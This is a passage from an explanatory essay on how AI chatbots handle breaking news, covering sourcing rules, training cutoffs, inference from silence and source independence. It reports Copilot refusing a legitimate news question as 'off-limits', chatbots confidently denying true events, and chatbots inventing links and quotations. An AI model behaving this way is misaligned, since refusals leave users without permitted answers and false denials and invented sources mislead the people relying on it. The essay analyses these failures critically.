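The rules also depend on an editor who is responsible for the decision. AP managers have to know who an anonymous source is, and editors have legal reasons to be careful. Columbia Journalism Review's *How the New York Times lost a defamation trial* describes the newsroom's first defamation loss in the United States in more than fifty years, in a case involving an anonymous source. Nobody normally reads a chatbot's answer before the user does. The developer can set general rules beforehand, but it can't decide whether this story about Varga is ready. Human oversight is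 under growing pressure in newsrooms too. In Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture*, 20 media managers explain how they are changing their workflows because of AI.

Finally, a news agency can hold a story for an hour and lose only its lead over competitors, whereas a model has to give the user some answer right away.

A model therefore cannot apply the exception for a single anonymous source. It doesn't know who the *Courier*'s officials are, so it cannot judge whether they are authoritative or trustworthy. It can only consider that the *Courier*'s editors were willing to publish. It can still apply a weaker form of the second-source requirement by looking for another outlet with its own sources.

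A model can follow almost all of the newsroom rules on attribution, because they require only the text of the report. The AP's rule for other outlets' anonymous stories suits a model especially well, since a model gets nearly all its news from other outlets. The model should name the *Courier*, keep the paper's description of its sources, and say whether the ministry has commented. It can also quote exactly, avoid presenting one source as several, and state what remains unknown. Reuters tells reporters to try to disprove their stories as well as prove them, and a model with search can do the same.

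The ban on repeating rumours is harder to apply to language models. An agency that ignores a rumour keeps it from many readers who would not otherwise have heard it. But a user who asks whether Varga has resigned has probably heard something already. Telling the user that the claim comes only from an anonymous post seems more helpful than not mentioning the post.

### The BBC and EBU toolkit for AI answers

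In October 2025 the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, adapted journalistic standards to AI systems. Yezza, Fletcher and Verckist (2025), in *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit*, set four requirements for an answer to a question about the news:

- **Accuracy.** Names, numbers, dates and places are correct, and quotations match the words in the cited source.
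- **Context.** The answer includes the facts and points of view that the user needs, and conveys how certain each statement is.
- **Separation of fact from opinion.** The answer attributes opinions clearly and correctly, including any judgement that the assistant adds itself.
- **Sourcing.** The answer cites suitable sources for its key claims. The toolkit justifies this by the lack of direct human editorial oversight, which leaves the checking to users.

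The toolkit is based on an audit in which 22 broadcasters examined more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in mid-2025. It sorts the failures they found into 38 types, and one answer can have several.

| Category | Types of failure |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Invented facts; misreporting a cited source; outdated information; wrong order of events; wrong cause; wrong scope; confused people, places or institutions; faulty logic |
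| Direct quotations | Invented quotation; altered wording; wrong or misleadingly described speaker; quotation not marked as one |
| Context | Missing facts; missing viewpoints; irrelevant material |
| Fact and opinion | Opinion presented as fact; opinion attributed wrongly or vaguely |
| Editorialising | The assistant's own slant, not marked as such |
| Sourcing | No sources; key claims without sources; irrelevant sources; too many or too few; outdated sources; unsuitable kinds, such as satire; weak editorial control; undisclosed partisanship; source does not support the claim; source hard for the user to check; invented source or link; false claim that an outlet has no coverage; outlet credited without a link to its work; agency report credited to the outlet that republished it |
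| Operation | Answer bends to the question's wording; refusal of a legitimate question; breach of law or journalistic ethics; wrong language; unsuitable tone; overconfident tone |

Many of these mistakes break ordinary newsroom rules. Copilot presented the White House's explanation of its tariffs as fact, although several economists had disputed it. An AP reporter would have had to attribute the explanation to the White House. Gemini made the opposite mistake when it listed SVT, the Swedish public broadcaster, among the critics of the Hungarian leader Viktor Orbán, although the criticism was not SVT's own.

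Perplexity treated a lack of coverage as a denial. When asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, it found nothing on the subject from the Georgian broadcaster 1tv.ge, yet concluded that, according to 1tv.ge, he had not. A reporter who found no coverage would have had nothing to attribute to the broadcaster.

A true answer can also break the rules. ChatGPT named a young victim in a Norwegian criminal case, though Norwegian outlets had generally withheld the name because of the victim's age. Copilot, by contrast, refused to discuss the Frosta case, in which a doctor in a small Norwegian town was accused of abusing patients. It called the subject "off-limits", although the national broadcaster had covered the case intensively. Yezza and colleagues count both as failures, so a model cannot satisfy the toolkit just by avoiding sensitive news.

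Sourcing accounts for 14 of the 38 types, partly because broadcasters have their own interest in it. The toolkit's stated aims include protecting media organisations' brands as well as informing the public, and the two usually coincide. When Gemini invented links to articles by the Norwegian broadcaster NRK, for example, users had no source to check, and NRK could look as if it had quietly removed its coverage.

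The toolkit has no separate failure type for asserting a report before it is sufficiently confirmed. Suppose a model had read NPR's article on 30 June and answered that Alito was retiring, with a correct link. The answer would have met the sourcing requirement but failed on accuracy, and nobody relying on the article alone could have known it was wrong until NPR retracted the article. The requirement to convey the right level of certainty would have been more useful at that point, because it would have given the model a reason to write that NPR was reporting the retirement and that the court had not announced it.

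## Claims about events after the training cutoff

A model that repeated NPR's story about Alito would have been wrong because it relied on a false report. Two AI systems made the opposite mistake on 3 January 2026, when they denied a true report that major news outlets had already published and suggested that anyone who believed it had fallen for misinformation.

### The Maduro test

Early that Saturday, US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. According to The Boston Globe's *Trump Venezuela updates* (2026), they took him and his wife overnight from their home on a military base, and a Justice Department plane carrying him landed in New York State later that day.

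A little before 9 a.m. Eastern time, WIRED magazine asked four AI systems why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured its leader. It used the free, default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, because most people have those, and Perplexity, a search service that advertises real-time answers. The technology site Slashdot reprinted passages from the replies in *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*.

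ChatGPT wrote "That didn't happen" and said Maduro was still in power. It suggested reasons for the user's "confusion", including sensational headlines, social media misinformation, and mistaking sanctions or criminal charges for military action. Perplexity said the question's premise was "not supported by credible reporting or official records". It said Maduro "remains the Venezuelan president as of late 2025" and that any sensational claims probably came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios.

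Gary Marcus, a critic of language models whom WIRED's executive editor consulted that morning, writes in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Gemini did not make this mistake. He also points out that accurate reports were already online when WIRED asked its question.

Repeat tests over the next two days gave mixed results. When Marcus tried ChatGPT a couple of hours later, OpenAI had apparently fixed the problem. A Slashdot reader got up-to-date answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot that afternoon. But the Indian news outlet Republic World (2026), on a page last updated on 5 January, reported a test in which ChatGPT still rejected the premise, while Gemini, Grok and Perplexity confirmed the capture.

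In the most informative repeat, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave ChatGPT WIRED's question again on 5 January. This time ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. The version that WIRED used had a training cutoff of September 2024, and OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained it in two days. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) therefore traces the failure to "inconsistent decisions about when to activate Web search tools."

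One repeat is not enough to tell whether the system's decisions vary by chance or OpenAI changed something in between, as Marcus suspects. Republic World's result suggests that any fix was incomplete. Either way, the old training text alone does not explain the wrong answer, because the same model could answer correctly when it searched.

### Why a system with search may not search

Searching takes computing power and makes the user wait, so most AI services do not search for every question. Software called a router selects the questions to search for, based on their wording and context. Companies do not disclose how their routers work, according to Columbia Journalism Review, and the rules probably change often. A router can mistakenly skip a search when the training text is not enough to answer the question.

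It may have been unusually hard to tell that WIRED's question needed a search. The question contained no word such as "today" or "latest", and it presupposed the invasion. For a model whose training data ends in September 2024, it would have closely resembled "Why did France invade Norway?", which has a false premise that a model can correct from memory.

Perplexity's spokesperson, Jesse Dwyer, told WIRED that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". Columbia Journalism Review takes this to mean that the system used less computing power on the question and may have answered from outdated data. If so, the filter did the opposite of what was needed, because the more surprising a piece of news is, the more a question about it resembles a hoax and the more the user needs a search.

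WIRED called the wrong answers "expected behavior" for systems with a training cutoff. Marcus argued similarly that pure language models are "inevitably stuck in the past". Columbia Journalism Review disagreed and called it a product defect when a company advertises live search but its system doesn't use it for a plain question about current events. It also objected that WIRED's advice to remember the cutoff puts the burden on users, who can't see how the router handled their question.

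Columbia Journalism Review has the better argument about products, because a system with an old cutoff can still answer questions about the news. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* tested six chatbots for two weeks in February 2026, using 150 multiple-choice questions a day based on that day's BBC stories. Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% correctly, although Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide* gives its cutoff as January 2025. Choosing from a list is easier than answering WIRED's open question, but no system could reach that score using only text more than a year old.

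Even when a model has no search, the cutoff explains only why it has no record of the capture, not why it denies that the capture happened. One Slashdot reader remarked that nobody would have complained if the chatbots had said they didn't know about recent events.

Columbia Journalism Review is arguably too generous in calling Perplexity's reply technically accurate because it included the phrase "as of late 2025". That phrase qualifies only the statement about who was president. The statement that there had been no invasion was undated and false.

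The mistake also spread to a web page about the test. The AI Report's *AI Chatbots Show Mixed Accuracy on Breaking News Events* summarized WIRED's article and described the raid as a "fabricated scenario" that WIRED had used to test the chatbots. A model that later searched for the capture could find that page.

### When silence counts as evidence

The denials make sense as the result of a common inference: if the United States had captured Maduro, there would be reports of it, and the model has no such reports, so the capture did not happen.

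People often reject a claim on the grounds that they would have heard about it if it were true, and they are often right. Someone who hears that the Eiffel Tower collapsed last month can reject the claim without looking anything up. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg analysed this reasoning in *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011). The hearer relies on the fact that no report has arrived and on the assumption that one would have arrived if the claim were true. That assumption is reasonable only if the hearer's sources cover events of that kind.

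Goldberg calls this condition epistemic coverage. *The epistemology of absence-based inference* uses it to distinguish the inferences from silence that are good from the many that logicians classify as fallacies. Coverage can fail because no reporter is following the subject, because too little time has passed for a report to appear (the "by now" in Goldberg's title), or because the report exists but hasn't reached the hearer. A person who has spent a month on a ship without radio or internet has no grounds for rejecting the story about the Eiffel Tower, and a model without search is in the same position for everything after its training cutoff.

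Bayes' rule shows how much the coverage matters. Let *c* be the share of events of a certain kind that would appear in the model's training text. If the event happened, the probability of silence is 1 − *c*. If it did not happen, silence is nearly certain, provided false reports of such events are rare. The likelihood ratio of silence is therefore

P(silence | event) / P(silence | no event) ≈ (1 − c) / 1 = 1 − c

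The table applies this to a claim that a minister has resigned, starting from a probability of 20%. The coverage figures are invented.

| When the resignation supposedly happened | Coverage | Likelihood ratio of silence | Probability after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years before the cutoff | 99% | 0.01 | 0.25% |
| Shortly before the cutoff | 40% | 0.6 | 13% |
| After the cutoff | 0% | 1 | 20% |

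If a claimed event would have happened years before the cutoff, its absence from the training data is 100 to 1 evidence against the claim, and a model can reasonably deny it. For an event close to the cutoff, when coverage is still thin, the same absence barely lowers the probability. For an event after the cutoff, it doesn't change the probability at all. ChatGPT and Perplexity treated a claim about an event after the cutoff as if the event would have happened years before it.

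The 99% is also too high if the model can't recall everything it read. If it can recall only 80% of the events in its text, the effective coverage falls to 0.99 × 0.8, or about 79%. The ratio is then 0.21, or roughly 5 to 1 against the claim instead of 100 to 1. Coverage also varies with the size of the event, from thousands of articles for the capture of a president to possibly none for a village councillor's resignation.

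A single outlet covers far less than a model's whole training text. In the example from the *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit*, Perplexity treated a lack of coverage by the Georgian broadcaster 1tv.ge as a denial that Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. If 1tv.ge reports on, say, 10% of controversies involving American businesspeople, the lack of coverage has a likelihood ratio of 0.9, so it is almost no evidence about what Musk did.

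### Whether models have the right dates

A model needs today's date and its knowledge cutoff to determine which row of the table applies. Research from 2025 and 2026 suggests that models are often wrong about both.

A developer can give a model today's date in the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this works. It measured a model's sense of the current year both by asking for the year and by giving the model unfinished sentences such as "In 2021 there", which it may continue with "was" or "will". The model's implied present was the first year for which the present and future forms became more likely than the past forms.

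In 13 models without later training as assistants, the year implied by the models' verbs was on average only 0.85 years from the cutoff, so their verbs place the present roughly where the training text stops. A system prompt with a different date changed the stated year in 94.6% of cases but the implied year in only 1.7%. Fine-tuning on text with altered years brought the implied year to the target in just one of eight models. Directly editing the weights could change either the stated year or the implied year, but not both together.

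A model may therefore state correctly that it is 2026 and still write as if its cutoff were the present. This could be one reason a model replies that Maduro "is still in power". The experiment mostly used small models, and verb choice after a short phrase is a narrow test. A model that writes out its reasoning could subtract its cutoff date from the current date before answering.

The same problem has appeared in a much larger model. Storyboard18 (2025), drawing on an account by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, reported that in November 2025 Gemini 3 continued to give the wrong year despite evidence that it was 2025. The model corrected the year only after it gained access to real-time information.

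Models are unreliable about their own training cutoffs. In the *LLMLagBench* tests, Claude Sonnet 4 gave its cutoff as April 2024, but Anthropic's stated date was January 2025, and the benchmark found that the model's knowledge fell off around December 2024. Claude 3 Opus answered 2021, about two years too early. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's knowledge can extend a few months past the developer's stated cutoff.

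In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models on 2,226 individual dated facts about the US economy from 1999 to 2026, such as monthly inflation, share prices and interest-rate decisions. Models were first asked to pick the right value from a short list. In a separate question, they picked a value again, together with a statement that they knew it or were guessing. The measure of knowledge excluded numerical facts that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's figure, which left chance accuracy at about 27%.

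GPT-5 answered 76% of the remaining facts correctly, but it claimed to know only 38% of the full set. Within the period its training covered well, it was right about 75% of the facts it claimed not to know. A model like this will sometimes withhold a correct answer, which is a fairly mild fault.

Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, made the more dangerous error. Its stated cutoff was December 2023, but its accuracy fell to chance for facts after mid-2021, and it still claimed to know facts from as late as early 2023. For those seven or so quarters, it would presumably have treated having no record of an event as evidence that the event hadn't happened, even though it had almost no coverage of the period. Monthly economic figures are harder to remember than the fall of a president, so its coverage of major news probably extended later. The result still shows that a stated cutoff, or a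 model's own claim to know, can be a poor guide to coverage.

Qian and colleagues also told GPT-5 to answer as if on a specified past date. The share of facts it reported as already known fell from 39% to 1%, while its accuracy barely changed. As with the verbs, the date in the prompt had much more effect on the model's reports about its knowledge than on the knowledge itself.

### Checking the date before answering

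These findings support a procedure in which the software supplies both dates and the model compares them explicitly:

1. **Estimate when the event would have happened.** If a question gives no date, the model should allow for the possibility that the event happened today.
2. **Compare that date with the cutoff and with today's date.** Where the developer gives two cutoffs, the relevant one is the reliable knowledge cutoff. Silence is strong evidence only for prominent events well before it.
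3. **Search if the event may fall near or after the cutoff.** The model should do this even if the claim seems absurd.
4. **If search is unavailable or fails, withhold.** The model should not deny the claim. It can give the last thing it knew, with the date.

With a training cutoff of September 2024 and no search tool, ChatGPT could have answered: "I can't confirm whether US forces have captured Maduro. My information ends in September 2024, when he was president, and I can't look up anything newer here."

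Today's date matters because facts go out of date at different rates. Suppose 2% of ministers leave office each month. A minister named in the training text then has a 98% chance of still being in office after one month, and about a 74% chance (0.98^15) after the 15 months between September 2024 and early January 2026. A model that names the minister without giving a date will be wrong about one time in four. The model doesn't need to give a date for facts that rarely change, such as the height of a mountain.

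A model that can search still has to compare dates. The toolkit gives an example from May 2025 in which ChatGPT named Francis as the current pope, although the page it cited reported that Francis had died and Leo XIV had succeeded him. In June 2025, Copilot wrote that two stranded astronauts "are expected to return to Earth in February". The astronauts were already back, and the error could have been caught from the date alone because February had passed.

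A model that cannot search may still doubt a claim about an event after its training cutoff because events of that kind are rare. This doubt rests on the event's prior probability, and the absence of a record in the training data gives no further reason for it. The procedure does not require a model to ignore reports it remembers from after its stated cutoff, since those reports are still evidence.

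### What system prompts tell Claude about the cutoff

Anthropic publishes some of its system prompts, and they contain much of this procedure. The September 2026 prompt in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives the end of June 2026 as the reliable cutoff and supplies the current date. Claude should answer as a well-informed person from June 2026 would when talking to someone from today. When asked who holds an office, for example, it should give its latest information, warn that this may be outdated and recommend a web search. The central rule is that Claude "neither confirms nor denies" claims about later events that it cannot verify without search. A prompt published that autumn for Claude Opus 5 has the same rule, with a cutoff at the end of May.

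This is the right rule for a model without search, but a prompt shows only what Anthropic wants Claude to do. The research on dates gives some reason to doubt that an instruction is always enough.

Anthropic has also added notices about particular events. The Opus 5 prompt of 30 October 2026 says that Anthropic suspended access to two of its models on 12 June to comply with US export controls, and restored it on 1 July. It tells Claude that these events came after its training data, that Claude should confirm them if asked, and that Claude "doesn't deny the suspension happened".

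According to the programmer Simon Willison, an earlier notice in the prompt for Claude 4.6 stated that Donald Trump was the current president and had taken office on 20 January 2025. Willison says the model would otherwise deny this, because of its cutoff and because it had learned that Trump falsely claimed to have won the 2020 election. Yet Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists August 2025 as the cutoff for the 4.6 models, seven months after the inauguration. If Willison is right, this case resembles the Vietnamese province reform, where models had learned of a change but still answered from the larger body of older text. Anthropic dropped the notice for Claude 4.7, whose cutoff was January 2026.

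Each such notice covers one event, and a developer can write it only after noticing the problem. OpenAI and Perplexity could not have written one about Maduro's capture before it happened. For unexpected news, a system depends on its general rule and on a search. Anthropic's rule about search is harder to examine. *System prompts* explains that the published versions apply to some chats with web search turned off. Anthropic does not publish the versions for chats with search turned on, where instructions about when to search would naturally appear.

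## Tracing a report to its origin and counting independent sources

A search about a big story usually returns several pages. Suppose a model looks up Ana Varga's resignation two hours after the *Courier* published its story. It might find the *Courier* article, a radio station's summary of it, two websites that rewrote the summary, and a social media post by someone who had read one of the websites. All five pages state that Varga has resigned, but the last four add little or no evidence to the first. To judge how much evidence it has, the model needs to work out each page's chain of transmission, the series of speakers and texts through which the news passed from a witness to that page.

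### Whether every link in the chain has to know

Many philosophers have held that speakers can pass on only the knowledge they have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the transmission view and compares it to memory. Just as people cannot remember what they never knew, nobody can learn from Gretchen that the bakery is closed unless she knows that it is. Philosophers disagree about whether a language model knows anything. If it doesn't, the transmission view implies that no user could come to know from its answer that Varga had resigned, even if the answer was accurate.

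Jennifer Lackey rejects the transmission view because of cases like that of Stella, a creationist teacher. Stella thinks teachers should present what the evidence supports, so she consults good sources and tells her class that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*. She does not believe this, and therefore does not know it, but her pupils seem to learn it from her.

In Lackey's second case, a brain lesion makes Bertha mistake every kind of animal for some other kind, and an operation then makes her misreport her beliefs in a way that exactly cancels the error. When she sees a horse, she believes it is a cow and tells people it is a horse. Her beliefs about animals are false and her statements are lies, but anyone who believes what she says will be right about the animals. Lackey concludes that hearers learn from a speaker's words and not from the speaker's beliefs, which Philosophy Now's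 *Learning from Words* calls the "statement view" of testimony.

Defenders of transmission have answers to both cases. Faulkner (2009), in a review of Lackey's *Learning from Words*, argues that Stella's pupils know about evolution because her lesson connects them to someone who does know, such as the biologist behind the textbook, and that only one person in the chain needs the knowledge. Carter and Nickel, in *On Testimony and Transmission*, reply with a chain in which nobody before the students has it. A religious physicist observes a particle whose existence contradicts the physicist's faith, two equally religious referees repeat the experiment, and Stella teaches the result. None of the four believes the particle exists, yet the students still seem to learn that it does.

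Faulkner objects that Bertha's hearers are using her as a thermometer. They can learn from her if they have evidence that her statements are reliable, but this isn't the same as taking her word. The objection matters for a theory of testimony but much less for users of a language model, since a person can learn the temperature from a good thermometer.

Carter and Nickel describe a link that resembles a model more closely. Rupert has laryngitis and a broken internet connection, so his eight-year-old son Ian phones the provider and repeats its instructions without understanding them. Rupert fixes the connection. His success depends on the provider being right and on Ian repeating the words accurately, but not on Ian's opinion of the instructions. Similarly, a model that passes on the *Courier*'s story needs a reliable origin and has to copy the story accurately.

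Robert Audi worries that Stella would teach whatever the school required, so pupils who rely on her word alone are right only because the school happened to require something true. This worry applies even more strongly to models, since a model may repeat a false page from a search as fluently as a true one. Sebastian Kletzl suggests that Stella's statements carry an implied "according to the textbooks". A model that names the *Courier* when relaying its report makes that qualification explicit, so the user can judge the paper as well as the model.

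### How a report weakens as people pass it on

John Locke argued in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689) that testimony becomes weaker evidence each time someone passes it on. A credible witness's account of an event is good evidence. The account is weaker evidence when an equally credible person repeats it, and weaker still when a third person repeats it from the second. Locke complained that many people reason the opposite way and treat an old claim as beyond question because so many writers have copied it from one another.

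A simple model puts numbers on this. Suppose the report is a yes or a no, such as whether the minister resigned, and each relay hears only the previous version and reverses it by mistake with probability *e*. If *a* is the probability that the current version is right, the next version is right with probability

a × (1 − e) + (1 − a) × e

The second term covers a relay that receives a wrong version and accidentally corrects it. Subtracting ½ shows that each relay multiplies the report's advantage over a coin toss by 1 − 2*e*. A report that begins with certainty therefore has, after *n* relays,

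accuracy = (1 + (1 − 2e)^n) / 2

The table shows the result for an error rate of 5%. The likelihood ratio is the accuracy divided by the probability of error.

| Relays | Accuracy | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 19 |
| 2 | 90.5% | 9.5 |
| 5 | 80% | 3.9 |
| 10 | 67% | 2.1 |
| 20 | 56% | 1.3 |

With prior odds of 1 to 4 that Varga would resign, a report relayed once would raise the probability to 83%, but the same report relayed five times would raise it only to 49%.

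In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, Pierre-Simon Laplace calculated that when twenty witnesses pass a story from one to the next and each is 90% reliable, the probability of the event falls below one in eight. He raised 0.9 to the twentieth power, which gives the chance that none of the twenty made a mistake. The yes-or-no formula gives about 51% for the same chain, because two mistakes can cancel out and a worthless report is still right half the time. Laplace's calculation suits names and figures better, because if one relay changes a death toll from 31 to 13, a later mistake is very unlikely to change it back.

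The formula does not apply when an outlet has access to more than the previous version. If five outlets each read the original ministry statement, the fifth is as accurate as the first, at 95%. An outlet that phones the ministry can even be more accurate than the page that prompted the call. The formula also does not apply to automatic copying, since the fiftieth reprint of an agency story normally has the same words as the first, including any agency errors.

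Real mistakes also tend to go in one direction. A writer in a hurry is more likely to turn "is expected to resign" into "has resigned" than the reverse. If each relay made that mistake 5% of the time and never made the reverse one, the likelihood ratio for a report that someone "has resigned" would be 20 after one relay and about 4.4 after five, so the decline is much the same.

A model with search should open the original article instead of relying on a summary. This removes the relays between the article and the model, but the model still relies on the *Courier*'s reporter for what the officials said.

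### How much models discount hearsay

If each step away from the source weakens a report, a model should respond less to something it hears second-hand. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) tested whether models do. The experiment used 240 descriptions of everyday scenes, taken from image captions. Each came with a hypothesis about the scene, a sentence that made the hypothesis more likely and another that made it less likely. A model gave a probability for the hypothesis without either sentence and, in separate calls, with one of them added. The prompt introduced the added sentence with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that".

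The experiment covered 15 configurations, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and several small open models, though most received only half the scenes. When the prompt stated the new sentence as something learned, the probability moved in the right direction by 16.1 to 28.9 points on average. Adding "Someone said that" reduced the movement by 2.0 to 8.9 points in 13 configurations. The other two, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.5-4B, showed no reliable difference.

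The discount was modest. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the average shift in probability fell from 25.3 points to 19.9, so a remark by an unidentified person had nearly four-fifths of the effect of an established fact. That discount may be reasonable for a remark about what is happening in a photograph, where few people would have a reason to lie, but it would be far too small for an anonymous claim about a war. Jhang's data don't show how large the shift should be, because the annotators recorded only whether each sentence should raise or lower the probability.

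The hearsay wording also made some probabilities move the wrong way. In Claude Sonnet 5.5, the share of reversals rose from 7.9% to 12.5%. One scene showed two college football players in a game. When the prompt stated that the players were all ten years old, Google's small Gemma 26B model lowered its probability for the hypothesis from 80% to 0%. When the prompt reported the same claim as something "someone said", the model raised the probability to 100%. A model that disbelieved the remark should have stayed near 80%. Some reversals are probably noise, since each probability came from a separate call.

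These results also suggest a risk when one AI system summarises pages for another. A summary that shortens "someone said that Varga resigned" to "Varga resigned" would probably make the second system a few points more confident without any new evidence.

### Three reports, or one report three times

Bayes' rule shows why newsrooms want their second source to be independent. Take a claim with prior odds of 1 to 20, or about 5%, and suppose that each report of it has a likelihood ratio of 4. If three outlets learned of the event separately, the ratios multiply:

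1/20 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 64/20 = 3.2

Odds of 3.2 to 1 are a probability of about 76%. If the second and third outlets merely copied the first, their reports would have appeared whether or not the event had happened, so each has a ratio of 1:

1/20 × 4 × 1 × 1 = 4/20 = 0.2

That is a probability of about 17%, so a model that mistakes the copies for separate reports will wrongly treat the claim as probably true.

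Often the model cannot tell whether the second outlet copied. Let *k* be the probability that it did, in which case it was bound to publish once the first had. Otherwise, suppose it had a 40% chance of running the story if the claim was true and a 10% chance if it was false. The ratio of the second report is then

(k + (1 − k) × 0.4) / (k + (1 − k) × 0.1)

With *k* at zero, the ratio is 4. A 10% chance of copying cuts it to 2.4, and a 50% chance cuts it to about 1.3. The exact figures depend on the assumed 40% and 10%, but even a moderate suspicion of copying usually removes most of the value of a second report, because copying so easily explains why the report exists.

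Agreement between two sources can mislead even when neither copied the other. In a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two detectives each report that exactly one thief stole the curry from a restaurant. One has good evidence that Steph acted alone, and the other has equally good evidence that Seth did. Their shared conclusion seems well supported until a hearer asks for their reasons, which contradict each other. Two newspapers could likewise agree that Varga has resigned, while one reports that she accepted a job abroad and the other that the prime minister dismissed her. A model should therefore compare the details of two reports before treating one as confirmation of the other.

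### Whether followers add any evidence

Alvin Goldman's *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) applies this reasoning to a novice choosing between two groups of experts. Goldman argues that the larger group does not always deserve more trust, and gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Once the guru accepts a claim, these followers, whom Goldman calls non-discriminating reflectors, will accept it whether it is true or false. Their agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1, so even a thousand of them add no evidence to the guru's own opinion. Goldman makes the same point about rumours, which gain no support when people who accepted them uncritically repeat them.

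Goldman does not require complete independence. A follower who would reject some of the guru's false claims adds a little evidence by accepting a claim.

David Coady (not the C. A. J. Coady of the debate about reductionism) replied that followers choose their gurus. If people have even a slight ability to recognise who is reliable, a large following is evidence that the guru is reliable, even though every follower just repeats the guru's views. This is correct, but such evidence is easy to count twice. A model that already gives the *Courier*'s story a high likelihood ratio because other journalists respect the paper should not raise its confidence again when those journalists repeat the story. Coady's argument is more useful when the model has never come across the outlet.

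Lackey replies that followers who all depend on one source can still think for themselves, by assessing the source and staying alert to reasons for rejecting its claims. Their agreement then counts as evidence, because each has compared the claim with everything else they know and found no objection. An editor deciding whether to repeat the *Courier*'s story might assess it this way.

Goldman's formula can accommodate such editors. Suppose an editor repeats 50% of the true stories he receives and 40% of the false ones. Each repetition then has a ratio of 1.25, and ten together would have a ratio of about 9. But the ten ratios multiply only if the editors would make different mistakes. If all ten relied only on the *Courier*'s name, they would make the same ones.

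How closely news outlets resemble Goldman's followers therefore depends on how they work. A website that republishes stories automatically is a non-discriminating reflector, but a specialist reporter who reads the court papers before rewriting a story is not. Most rewriting of a fast-moving story is probably closer to automatic republishing, because the writers have only minutes and work from the same page.

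### The Chinese cargo flights to Iran

In June 2025 a story about Chinese cargo planes flying to Iran showed how quickly copies of a report can spread. Israel and Iran began exchanging missile attacks on 13 June, and Iranian airspace closed to commercial flights. Social media users soon posted screenshots from Flightradar24, a website that maps aircraft using signals from their transponders. The screenshots showed a plane icon over Iran for a flight by Cargolux, a Luxembourg airline that regularly carries freight from China. According to the posts, the plane had switched off its transponder and flown secretly to Iran.

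Cargolux denied this almost at once, stating on 15 June that none of its flights used Iranian airspace and blaming incorrect data in a public app (Chronicle.lu, 2025). Flightradar24 explained the error the same day. When an aircraft leaves the range of the site's receivers, the site estimates its position by assuming the shortest route to its destination. One of the planes had lost coverage while descending into Ashgabat, in neighbouring Turkmenistan, so the map continued its path across Iran. Air Cargo News (2025) adds that the line for one of the flights was grey, the colour the site uses for estimates.

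Two days later, the British newspaper *The Telegraph* published the story anyway. The Belarusian news site Charter 97 (2025) repeated *The Telegraph*'s claim that at least three Chinese cargo planes had flown to Iran in three days. The Standard's *Mysterious disappearance of Chinese cargo flights near Iran raises questions*, published in Hong Kong, credited the tracking data to *The Telegraph* and Fox News. The Australian site News.com.au also carried the story. By 19 June, the American site The Washington Stand had introduced it with "As reported by numerous outlets" in *China Sends 3 Mysterious Cargo Planes toward Iran* (2025).

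NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, checked the flight numbers in the screenshots against Flightradar24's records and found that none of the flights had landed in Iran or crossed it (Talbot and Olson, 2025, *AI False Claims Monitor*). A Flightradar24 spokesperson confirmed this by email. Six days after the claim first appeared, NewsGuard asked 11 chatbots whether the tracking data showed that China had sent military aid to Iran by cargo plane, and six said it did. Perplexity's automated account on X had also endorsed the story, writing that "Multiple credible reports confirm that a Chinese cargo plane recently landed in Iran".

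The reports described here all rest on the same tracking data. The three flights also don't count as separate observations, because they all followed a similar route towards the edge of the site's coverage, so one gap in coverage could produce the same false path each time. Sources are independent when their errors do not share a cause, and here a single cause lay behind every screenshot and article.

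The claim also grew as it spread. The Standard reported that the planes vanished from radar near Iranian airspace, which was fairly close to the data. The Washington Stand wrote that the first plane appeared to enter that airspace. Charter 97's summary said the planes had flown to Iran, and Perplexity's post said one of them had landed there. These accounts did not copy each other in that order, but Locke's argument would lead us to expect differences of this kind.

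The two denials deserve different weights. An airline has a strong interest in denying secret flights to a war zone, and Cargolux might have issued the same statement if the story had been true. Flightradar24's explanation was much more damaging because it concerned the story's origin. If the site draws a path across Iran whenever a plane drops out of coverage there, the icon would have appeared whether or not the plane entered the country. The screenshot's likelihood ratio then falls to about 1, so every article that relied on the screenshot loses its support.

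The denial and the explanation had been public for at least four days when Talbot and Olson asked their question, so checking the story didn't require phoning the airline, which a chatbot cannot do. A chatbot would have had a reasonable chance of finding both if it had looked for the story's origin instead of more outlets repeating it.

### What repetition does to a model's answer

Six of the 11 answers were wrong, but it is unclear whether the copies or the newspapers' reputation persuaded the chatbots. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) describes a controlled experiment that separated the two effects in 13 open models from the Qwen, OLMo, Llama and Gemma families. The researchers invented people, companies and places so that the models could not know the right answer from training. Each model read two tables that disagreed on one fact, such as a person's date of birth,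 and chose between the two values. The researchers measured how much the probability of each choice changed when they attributed the tables to different sources.

The models generally preferred government agencies to newspapers, and both to private individuals and social media accounts. Repetition overturned this ranking. Schuster and colleagues set a government agency against social media accounts in three ways:

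| Evidence on the social media side | Average shift towards it |
|---|---|
| The same table twice, from two accounts | 33.9 points |
| The same table twice, from one account | 30.0 points |
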